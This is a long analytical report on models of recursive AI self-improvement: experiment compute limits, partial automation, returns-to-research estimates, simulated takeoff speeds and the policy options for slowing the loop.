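Much of the computing power that researchers use today produces little knowledge, because some experiments have bugs and others continue long after the answer is clear. With plenty of AI labour, a company could check every experiment before running it, stop it once the answer was clear, and compare the result with everything already known. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the effect of better workers, while the economic estimates of σ measure only the effect of more workers.

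In principle, thinking could replace experiments altogether. Forethought gives a toy example, which it credits to Greenblatt, in which enough AI researchers do all the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. But they would run on the same chips and use far more computation than the training run itself. Forethought doesn't consider this practical and uses the example only to show that the formula's hard limit can't be literally true.

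AI researchers could also turn to work that needs few large experiments, such as building better tools for a finished model, writing better instructions for it or giving it a short period of further training. Forethought objects that the formula assumes a shortage of computing holds back every kind of research equally, when researchers could choose the kinds that need a lot of thought but little computing. This would help at first, but a company that moves its researchers away from a promising field for lack of chips loses whatever they would have found there.

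Forethought guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit on the speed of progress at 32 times or more. It rejects lower values mainly because they imply speed limits it finds implausibly low, after discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. That is a reasonable opinion, but the speed limit is the point the sceptic disputes. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software gains worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computation would arrive within a year on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson's earlier report cut its estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for constant hardware. The estimate would be lower if progress needs large experiments and higher if better tools and instructions help a lot.

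### The months it takes to train a new model

Even if a company can run enough experiments, it may have to train a new model before it can use what its researchers have found. If each generation of AI researchers can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes months to train, training time limits how fast the loop can go.

Eth and Davidson's main answer is that a company can use part of each software gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a training run takes two months, and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the next run to a third of the length and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. If it did this every time, the runs would take about 61 days, then 20, then 7, and so on, for a total of about three months.

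However, about a third of each gain, measured in doublings, goes into saving time instead of building a more capable model. The example also assumes a 30-fold gain before every run, which researchers would have to find in a few days by the fourth generation. So it shows that training time needn't stop a loop that is already accelerating fast, but not that the loop would accelerate.

How long companies train their models is partly a business decision. Today a company gains by waiting, since chips get cheaper and a longer run makes a better model. In a fast-moving loop, a model would be out of date soon after it was finished, so the company would prefer to finish earlier. Improvements that need no new training run, such as compressing the model or rewriting the code that runs the chips, would give the company more AI researchers the same day. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would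 probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They allow that it could still prevent one if every method of avoiding long training runs fails and the runs can't keep getting shorter without reducing r too much.

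## When AI can do only part of the research

Even if a company has enough chips for experiments, its automated researchers might not be able to do the whole job. Forethought's analysis starts from AI that can already do all AI research. Companies will reach that point gradually, if they reach it at all, and until then people will have to do whatever the AI can't.

### People as the weak link

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving industries grow as a share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this to automation and argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. In one of the paper's simulations, machines end up doing almost every task, but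 machine work becomes so cheap that those tasks make up only about a third of the value of the economy's output. The few tasks still done by people make up the rest.

The research tasks that AI can't do can limit how much it speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes equal amounts of time for writing code, analysing results and deciding what to try next. If AI does the coding and the analysis instantly, the project still takes a third as long as before. Making the AI faster or cheaper won't shorten it any further.

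Aghion and colleagues show that a one-time rise in the share of research tasks machines can do gives research a one-time boost. If machines instead keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and research effort keeps growing even though people are always needed.

Later work disagrees about which of these cases matters more. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises papers by the economist Benjamin Jones and others in which the research steps that are hardest to improve hold back growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues lean towards the second view, though they call the evidence for it indirect.

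### Research as many tasks

Tadepalli models the argument with a company whose staff and chips stay fixed. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, all necessary. People can do every task, but AI can do only a share of them, α (alpha), which is his measure of capability. On the tasks AI can do, its labour and human labour are interchangeable.

The supply of AI labour, X, is the computing power available for running AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency, as in the earlier equation E = cA. L is the human staff, in the same units. If AI works on every task it can do and people do the rest, research effort is

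E = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ now describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, so neglected tasks limit the total. The formula holds until α reaches X/(L + X). Above that, the AI labour has more tasks than it can cover properly, so people help with them again. Effort is then L + X.

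The table gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone. The figures were calculated for this report from the formula, with σ set to 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

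A company whose AI gets cheaper without learning new tasks moves right along a row of the table. When AI can do half the tasks, raising its labour from 10 times the staff's to infinity increases research by less than 40%, because the people doing the other half limit the total (Baumol's effect). The most research the company can achieve is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

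If a company's AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper, the company may gain nothing. For example, when AI supplies 10 times as much labour as the staff, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% doesn't help, because the total is still only 11 times the staff's labour. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because, under Jones's law, a research workforce that never grows can't sustain exponential progress.

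### The lower return decides

In this model a single variable, the general level of AI technology, drives both capability and efficiency. That is a change from the earlier equations, where A stood for efficiency itself. The level rises according to Jones's law, so λ and β keep their meanings. Each 1% rise in it increases efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. Tadepalli then defines two returns:

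- efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β
- capability returns, r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the same r as before, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles when cumulative research doubles. Research effort can't grow faster than either the supply of AI labour or that ceiling for long, so progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

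The lower of the two returns also determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. In the model's long run, each extra 1% of cumulative research changes the growth rate by the lower return minus 1, in percent. If the lower return is 0.9, for example, the growth rate falls by 0.1%.

In this case, progress can explode without full automation. The share of research that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and whether progress explodes depends on how fast it shrinks. This makes the question easier to study, because researchers can observe the speed of automation now, but nobody can observe a fully automated AI company.

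### Efficiency sits on the threshold

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates an r_E of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides his pooled estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, which has been about 0.86 log points (2.4-fold) a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

At 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is slightly more than the doubling required to keep the growth rate steady, so progress would accelerate very mildly. By Tadepalli's formula, cumulative research (not counting duplicated work) would have to grow about 20,000-fold before the growth rate doubled.

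### From task lengths to a share of research

Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the automated share from the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes the people, at which the model succeeds half the time.

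Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. In the 96 tasks he uses, tasks longer than four hours take up 74% of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours take up 37%. A model whose horizon rose from four hours to eight would go from doing 26% of this work to doing 63%.

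To extend the calculation to longer tasks, he fits a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length cuts the share of hours spent on still longer tasks by the same fraction. His fit has an index, k, of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. Part of that growth came from enlarging training runs, which a company with fixed chips couldn't keep doing, so Tadepalli credits software with only 46% of it, or 0.89 log points a year. Multiplying that by 1.31 gives the rate at which the share of work only humans can do shrinks, 1.16 log points a year. At that rate, AI would take over about 69% of the remaining work each year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research rises 2.6 times as fast as the human-only share shrinks,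 or about 3 log points a year. Dividing this by staff growth gives capability returns of 3.45.

That looks well above 1, but the evidence for the fitted curve is thin. Only 15 of the tasks are longer than four hours. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead, k drops to 0.52 and, by the same arithmetic, the capability returns drop to about 1.4. Of the 31 tasks that METR estimates would take a person at least eight hours, only five have measured times, all 18.5 hours or less. Leaving out long tasks makes long work look rarer than it is, which pushes k up. A research project can last months, far outside the range of the data.

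METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and need little outside context. If AI improves more slowly on work without these features, the capability returns are lower than the horizon trend implies. Measuring the horizon at 50% success is less of a problem than it seems, because the horizon at 80% success has grown at the same rate and the calculation uses only the growth rate.

### Half of the simulated cases

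Tadepalli then varies six inputs over ranges that cover the published estimates, and calculates both returns for 200,000 random combinations. The median capability return is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, mainly because the ranges for k and σ are centered below his baseline values. The 95% range for the capability return is 0.60 to 8.22.

Capability returns exceed 1 in 85% of the combinations, and efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56%. Both exceed 1 in 49%, and those are the cases in which the model produces an explosion. In another 37%, AI learns new tasks fast enough but doesn't get cheaper fast enough. The reverse happens in 7%, and both returns fall short in the remaining 7%.

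Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of cases drawn from ranges he picked, not the probability of an explosion. He doesn't think data this noisy can support a precise probability. The median of the lower return is 0.99, which for practical purposes is the same as 1.07.

He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it is in 80% of the combinations. Another good reason for confidence, which he doesn't give, is that the comparison doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. Staff growth is the denominator of both returns, so it cancels out when they are compared, and the dispute over how to measure research effort doesn't affect which return is lower.

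That dispute still affects whether the lower one is above 1. Tadepalli lets the growth of research effort vary between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by about 23% a year, a much lower figure that he doesn't use. Dividing by that rate would raise the efficiency returns to about 4.4. Leading companies' own staff is the more natural choice for a study of their progress, though it leaves out research done elsewhere.

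The same caution applies to his finding about where better data would help most, because the percentages depend on the range he gives each input. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A wider range for research effort would increase its share of the uncertainty.

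### Where the estimates could go wrong

Tadepalli removes the effect of bigger training runs from the capability returns but not from the efficiency returns. If half of the measured gain in inference came from distillation and other uses of extra training computation, his pooled rate would drop from 0.92 to 0.63 log points a year, and the efficiency returns would drop to 0.73.

The two growth rates also cover different periods, as he acknowledges. The staff figures start in late 2022 and the inference figures in 2024, but half the weight in the pooled efficiency rate comes from studies of training that mostly cover the decade before. If AI companies hired more slowly in that decade, dividing by the recent hiring rate understates what the earlier research achieved. This error would be in the opposite direction from the one over training runs, and the data don't show which is larger.

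The model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stall the loop even when both returns are above 1.

Tadepalli built the model because he doubted that enough weak researchers could match a strong one, but the model makes the same assumption within each task. It treats an AI that does a task very well as equal to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, and for debugging he is probably right. The assumption is harder to accept for choosing research directions. An AI with better judgement than any human scientist would appear in the model only as cheap labour for that task, and because the tasks are complements, the others would soon limit the gain. Some forecasts expect superhuman research judgement to be a main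 driver of explosive progress, a route that Tadepalli's model leaves out.

It also treats η and μ as constants, so AI takes over the last few tasks as steadily as the first. Cunningham and colleagues think such exponents are likely to change as particular inputs run short, and they cite "lack of taste" in AI agents as one reason people might remain a bottleneck. If research judgement is the last thing AI learns, the human-only share could shrink quickly for several years and then stop shrinking.

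AI might eventually do every task, which the model rules out. The human ceiling would then disappear, leaving only the efficiency condition. In the simulations, the share of cases with an explosion would rise from 49% to 56%, because it would now include the 7% in which only capability fell short. The 37% of cases in which AI gets cheaper too slowly would still not have an explosion.

### Apples out of reach

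Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from a different picture of what AI agents lack. They compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree and an AI agent with a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the upper branches. People pick slowly and can reach everything. If q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a are the amounts of searching that people and robots have done, then

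share of apples left = q × e^(−h−a) + (1 − q) × e^(−h)

Suppose half the apples are within the robot's reach and people have already picked 80% of the tree. The robot can only pick the low apples that people missed, leaving 10% of the total on the upper branches. Adding a second robot or running the first one longer won't get those apples. People then go back to picking from the upper branches at the same proportional rate as before. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a lasting increase in speed.

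Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a person would in a week to a month. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the program himself, but he didn't consider them novel research.

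In a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 since May 2024. A new optimisation method devised by people cut training time by 21%, while two improvements credited to AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because the human improvement came when training still took half an hour and there were more improvements left to find.

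In Tadepalli's model, tasks recur, so an AI that can write code takes over coding permanently. In the apple-picking model, AI finds each improvement only once, so after it has found those within its ability, further progress by AI requires a better successor. Actual research includes both kinds of work. Researchers write and check code every day, but a faster way to multiply two particular matrices has to be found only once.

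They also differ over cost. Cunningham and Shetty assume there are always enough agents to find every improvement within their reach, as in the last column of the table, where AI labour is unlimited. Making agents cheaper therefore hardly matters. The loop sustains itself only if each generation's improvements extend AI's reach by more than the previous generation's did. On METR's measure, each doubling of the time horizon would have to produce enough new improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether it does depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered at the edge of what AI can do, which nobody has measured. Past growth in time horizons doesn't show whether AI would find enough of them, because people did most of the research behind that growth.

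The assumption that labour is abundant is reasonable for work like Karpathy's, where each trial took about five minutes on one chip. It is less reasonable for the first AI that can do a whole research project, if that AI is expensive to run. Cunningham and Shetty leave out the cost of experiments and describe the self-improving version of their model as a proof of concept.

### Slowing the loop by slowing efficiency

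Tadepalli concludes that if efficiency is the tighter constraint, a government trying to prevent an explosion would have the most effect by slowing efficiency gains. In his model, keeping the efficiency returns at or below 1 rules out an explosion, however fast AI learns new tasks. At his central estimate, cutting those returns by about 6% would be enough. In the model, slowing capability has no lasting effect on the pace of progress until the capability returns fall below the efficiency returns.

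The 6% cut needed to bring returns from 1.07 down to 1 is a very uncertain figure. At the upper end of his range, 2.52, the cut would have to be 60%, and at the lower end no cut is needed. A regulator would also have to limit the efficiency gained for a given amount of research, and outsiders currently can't measure either the gains or the research well. A company with returns just under 1 could still advance very fast, especially if it kept buying chips.

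A more practical difficulty is that efficiency in Tadepalli's model includes doing the same task better. A limit on efficiency would therefore have to cover an AI that writes more reliable code or picks better experiments at the same cost, as well as one that runs on fewer chips. Much of what AI companies call a more capable model would fall under such a limit. A narrower rule that covered only running costs would leave companies free to improve their AI researchers, which has the same effect on the feedback loop.

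This target is even harder to justify if Cunningham and Shetty are right that there is already plenty of AI labour for the work AI can do. Cheaper agents would then add little, and a government would have to slow the growth in what AI can do.

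## Simulations of how fast and how far the loop runs

A government choosing which part of the loop to slow would also want to know how much time it had. The returns to research show only whether the growth rate rises or falls. To estimate the timing in months or years, a simulation needs a starting speed and a stopping point as well. Davidson and Houlden built the most complete simulation that assumes a fixed stock of chips. Its results depend on how much research speeds up when AI takes over, whether progress then accelerates or slows, and how much further software can improve.

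### The jump when AI takes over

The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour immediately rises 900-fold. The pace of progress rises much less, because copies duplicate one another's work and the company's chips run no more experiments than before. If labour accounts for half of software progress and λ is 0.6, the 30-fold increase in copies multiplies the pace by 2.8 (30^0.3) and the 30-fold increase in speed multiplies it by 5.5 (30^0.5). Together they make progress 15 times as fast.

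Other methods give similar figures. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a tenfold speed-up for software alone, because they assume that software and chips have each supplied half of recent progress. When the same five researchers judged each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the equivalent figure was 28. A calculation based on how much researchers expect to slow down with a tenth of their computing power gives 21.

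Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8, below all of these, because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy gains before full automation arrives. They draw the speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. A range this wide is sensible, since the evidence is five people's guesses and a formula. Their estimate assumes that σ is 1. If σ were 0.8, limited computing power for experiments would hold the speed-up to about fivefold, which is below their median.

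### One path by hand

The simulation needs the pace of software progress before automation as an input. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months, counting each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software to allow for the models getting smarter.

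Take the median of every input. An eightfold jump cuts the first doubling from three months to about 11 days. Each later doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Its median is 0.3, which is λ multiplied by labour's half share. The median r is 1.2, after Davidson and Houlden's increase for smarter AI and their reductions for a fixed stock of chips. The factor is then 2^(−0.05), or 0.97, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days instead of 11.4.

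As software approaches its ceiling, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software. The median ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away at the 2020 to 2024 rate. Each of those years counts as two years of software progress, and software doubled four times a year, so the ceiling is 88 doublings away and r falls by 0.014 with each one.

After 15 doublings, a little under five months in, r drops below 1. At that point, a doubling takes 8.6 days, so the pace has risen by only a third. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times, equal to 4.4 years of AI progress at the earlier rate. The second year adds 1.4 years' worth and the third about half a year's.

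The table compares this path with two others, also calculated for this report from the published equations. All three have the same ceiling and p.

| Initial speed-up | Starting r | Progress in year one | Progress in year two | Shortest doubling of software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 times | 1.2 | 4.4 years' worth | 1.4 | 8.6 days |
| 32 times | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 days |
| 2 times | 2.4 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 19 hours |

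In the second row, r is 0.6 and the loop slows from the start, but the initial jump is so large that the first month brings ten months' worth of progress. Every doubling takes at least 15% longer than the last. The nineteenth takes about ten weeks, and a few months into the second year software is improving more slowly than it did before automation.

The company in the third row gets only a twofold jump, and after a year it has made almost exactly as much progress as the company in the second row. Ten weeks later it has made about four more years' worth. The difference is already visible at month twelve in the monthly pace, though not in the totals. By then the pace has fallen more than twentyfold at the second company and risen more than sevenfold at the third.

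### Where the 60% comes from

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges: 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, 0.4 to 3.6 for r, 0.15 to 0.6 for p, and 6 to 16 years of progress for the distance to the ceiling. In 57% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year or less, and in 18%, more than ten years did. They round these to 60% and 20% and advise against trusting more than one significant figure. For scale, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

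The first result depends surprisingly little on the returns to research. Three years of AI progress is six years of software progress, so it fits into one year if software improves six times as fast as before, on average. The range from 2 to 32 spans four doublings, and 2.4 of them, or 60%, lie above 6. If r were exactly 1 in every run and the ceiling never mattered, the answer would therefore also be 60%. In the simulation, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset one another. If the jump were fourfold instead of eightfold, the expected progress in the first year would be about two years, unless r is well away from 1.

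Over shorter periods, r matters a great deal. Fitting three years of progress into four months requires an average speed-up of 18. Only 21% of the runs start above that speed-up, but 41% of all runs make three years of progress in four months. Fitting ten years into four months requires an average of 60, almost twice the largest starting value, and 12% of the runs still do it. Those runs need a high r and a distant ceiling.

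Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the set-up. In one, the company spends part of each software gain on shorter training runs. In the other, AI takes over research gradually, so some of the easy gains are gone before full automation. Neither changed the conclusion that three years of progress in one year is likely and ten is unlikely.

The sceptics may be closer to this median path than their tone suggests. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. On the median path, progress accelerates through 15 doublings of software, or about seven and a half doublings (around 180-fold) of training efficiency. Most of the progress on that path comes after the acceleration ends, while the pace is falling but still very high.

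### What 35 doublings would mean

Thirty-five doublings multiply the research workforce by tens of billions, but no company will run that many times more copies. Most of the increase represents smarter and faster researchers, which the model converts into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. The result therefore depends mostly on the conversion rate, which is two doublings of copies for each doubling of training efficiency.

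Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt as an illustration. He thinks a millionfold rise in the computation effectively used to develop AI might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more able. A millionfold rise is about six years of progress at the recent rate, and the median path reaches it around the end of the second year. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and 30 times as fast, would end with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people. The gap in ability between each of them and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

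The model also assumes that p stays the same however large the workforce gets. At 0.3, the twentieth doubling of labour raises the pace by 23%, the same as the first. This is very generous if the doublings are extra copies, since a workforce that has already grown a millionfold would probably struggle to find separate work for another million people's worth of labour. It is easier to defend if they stand for better judgement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also argues that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway loop, and contrasts a focus on these limits with the conventional practice of inferring the outcome from historical growth rates.

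### How far software is from its limits

Nobody has a good way to measure the ceiling on efficiency. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, the only known system that learns to do research. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person does. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

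They then estimate how much better than a brain a learning system could be by multiplying seven rough factors. The largest concerns data. Language models do best with about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in the network. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in those 30 years, if it takes in one a second. An animal can't live long enough to fix this imbalance, but a designer could use a smaller network and train it for longer. They estimate the gain from this at 10 to 100,000 times. People also spend most of their time on things unrelated to their profession (3 to 10 times) and mostly learn from mediocre explanations (3 to 300 times). The other factors are the brain's physical constraints, the differences between individual people, flaws that evolution never removed, and the slowness of communicating through language.

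Multiplying the factors gives a limit between 10^4 and 10^14 times the efficiency of human learning. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain leaves room for software to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective training computation has grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

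The ceiling is the weakest number in the model, as they acknowledge. The largest efficiency gain they know of in practice is about a hundredfold over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. Even the low end of their range is ten thousand times that. The ceiling has little effect on the chance of making three years of progress in one year, because even its lowest value allows six years of progress. It matters more for bigger claims, because when the ceiling is drawn evenly from 6 to 16 years, 40% of the runs can never make ten years of progress.

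Ord lists other places where progress might stop. The training data may lack knowledge that people rarely write down, or the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of program could do with the same chips. The loop may also stall early because of a limitation in the AI that started it. He notes that people discussing an explosion sometimes tacitly assume that it ends only at the limits of intelligence, and then picture the result as almost all-knowing.

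### Cheaper copies alone

The ceiling above limits how good a model a given amount of training can produce. Davidson and Houlden suspect that there is a much closer limit on how far the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability can fall. Nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single word.

The distinction matters for the simplest form of the loop, in which AI researchers get cheaper but no better. Davidson and Houlden treat this as a separate case, and their steps allow a rough estimate of how it would go. Without the adjustment that doubles r to account for smarter AI, r is about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and software doubles every six months before automation instead of every three. If automation then makes progress eight times faster, the first doubling takes 23 days, and each later one takes 15% longer than the last. Ignoring the ceiling,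 efficiency doubles nearly nine times in the first year, so the same chips run about 400 times as many researchers. It doubles about four more times in the second year.

That would be an enormous change for a loop that is, strictly, fizzling.

### When chips and money join in

Assuming a fixed stock of chips simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out two other loops. AI researchers could design better chips, and the extra wealth that AI creates could pay for more chips and more research. Davidson and colleagues modelled both in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They treat research as connected fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. In their model, growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress,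 growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

Automating even a small share of chip research can make the loop accelerate when software research alone would not, as a rough original calculation with two fields shows. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in chip research, and people do the rest. Doubling the supply of AI labour then raises the effort in chip research by only a twentieth of a doubling. But the returns to chip research have been very high, about 5 to 7 by Davidson's estimates, so this yields 0.25 to 0.35 of a doubling in chip performance. Better chips run more AI researchers, just as better software does. The loop therefore accelerates if the r for software plus this 0.25 to 0.35 exceeds 1, which means the r for software needs to exceed only 0.65 to 0.75.

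With software returns (r) of 0.8, progress slows over time on fixed hardware but keeps accelerating in this calculation. Most estimates of r slightly below 1 would be high enough for acceleration, and money from a growing economy would lower the required value further.

The calculation, like any steady-growth argument, leaves out delays. A better chip design adds nothing until a factory has made the chips and a company has installed them, which takes a year or more, and a new manufacturing process takes much longer. Delays don't change the threshold, but they can postpone the acceleration by years. The six-year result also depends on software research being fully automated, and on AI doing a steady share of the work in fields where people might resist it or where laboratory experiments take time. A simulation can reach a singularity only if nothing in it caps progress, so the date is best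 read as the time by which the model's assumptions must have failed. The historical chip returns are probably somewhat too high, and with a return of 2, the 5% share would add only 0.1.

Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress software alone could make in a year or two, while Davidson and colleagues ask whether growth across the economy would keep speeding up once software research no longer needed people. That growth could keep speeding up even if the software loop by itself would have stalled.

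### Better judgement instead of more copies

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Davidson and Houlden describe this forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, as relying less on the returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI on their own, and then how much faster AI would do the same work.

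In AI 2027, the speed-up depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. A "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers but has weaker research taste, speeds up progress about fivefold. A "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher at everything, speeds it up 417-fold. Davidson and Houlden treat this second system as equal in number and speed to the AI workforce in their own model, where the formula gave a 15-fold speed-up from the same 900-fold increase in labour. So most of the gain in AI 2027 comes from replacing every average researcher with the equal of the best one.

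If a step would take people ten years, it takes two years at a 5-fold speedup and nine days at a 417-fold speedup. The forecast avoids estimating r, but it needs an estimate of how long people would take without AI, and there is no record of people building superhuman AI to base one on. The objection about experiments also applies, since a large training run takes longer than nine days. The forecast explicitly accounts for limited computing power and still predicts large gains.

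Davidson and Houlden put a chance of about 20% on an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario, a smaller disagreement than the difference in method would suggest. But a 417-fold jump is far outside their range, which stops at 32, and their model doesn't allow for an AI that sees a promising direction no number of ordinary researchers would have found. If such AI arrives, their estimate is too low. If research taste is the last thing AI learns, the relevant figure is the fivefold one for the coder, which is lower than their median.

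### How short a cycle can get

Two theory papers from late summer 2026 change how much weight the fastest simulated paths deserve. In the third row of the table, software doubles every 19 hours at its peak. Even the median path needs a doubling about every nine days. To match the median path, a company that updated its AI researchers once a month would need each update to make them as useful as a workforce about ten times as large.

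Ord argues that such paths break down when the generation time, the time an improvement takes to produce a better AI researcher, can't shrink further. He expects the minimum to vary widely across parts of the loop. A new scaffold (the tools and instructions around a model) can take seconds to design, a better training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The shortest cycles improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains.

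This suggests that an explosion would have three phases. The growth rate climbs while AI takes over from people and the cycle shortens, levels off at a very fast but steady rate once the cycle is as short as it can be, and falls as software nears its limits. Ord stresses that the plateau alone could be dangerous, because if AI only made research ten times as fast and nothing accelerated afterwards, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

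*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates a limit on how fast the extra progress from the loop can grow, using a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from epidemiology. The number compares the research gain that a small improvement feeds back through the development process with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from cycle to cycle. Adding staff or chips speeds everything up but doesn't change the number. However many a company adds, the extra progress can't grow faster than the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the lead over the path without the extra improvement would take at least ten months to double. On the simulated paths, software can double many times within such a cycle.

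Burtsev also extends the model to several developers who learn from one another through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose that each of two similar companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An r calculated from one company's records could therefore indicate a fizzle while the industry was accelerating, and a limit on one company might do little. Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as demonstrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

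### What the simulations can't settle

The percentages from Davidson and Houlden's runs describe how often their assumptions lead to a given result, not how often it happens in the world, and more runs wouldn't make them more accurate. The six-year singularity also depends on assumptions. Readers who disagree with an input can change it in Davidson and Houlden's online tool, but the tool can't show which inputs are correct.

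Davidson and Houlden's inputs are also probably more closely linked than their sampling allows. They draw r and p separately, although both depend on the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than from experiments, as does the initial jump. If experiments matter more than they assume, the jump, r and p are all smaller. Drawing the values separately therefore combines large jumps with poor returns, as in the second row of the table, too often. Linking them would presumably make both very fast and disappointing outcomes more likely, and those in the middle less likely.

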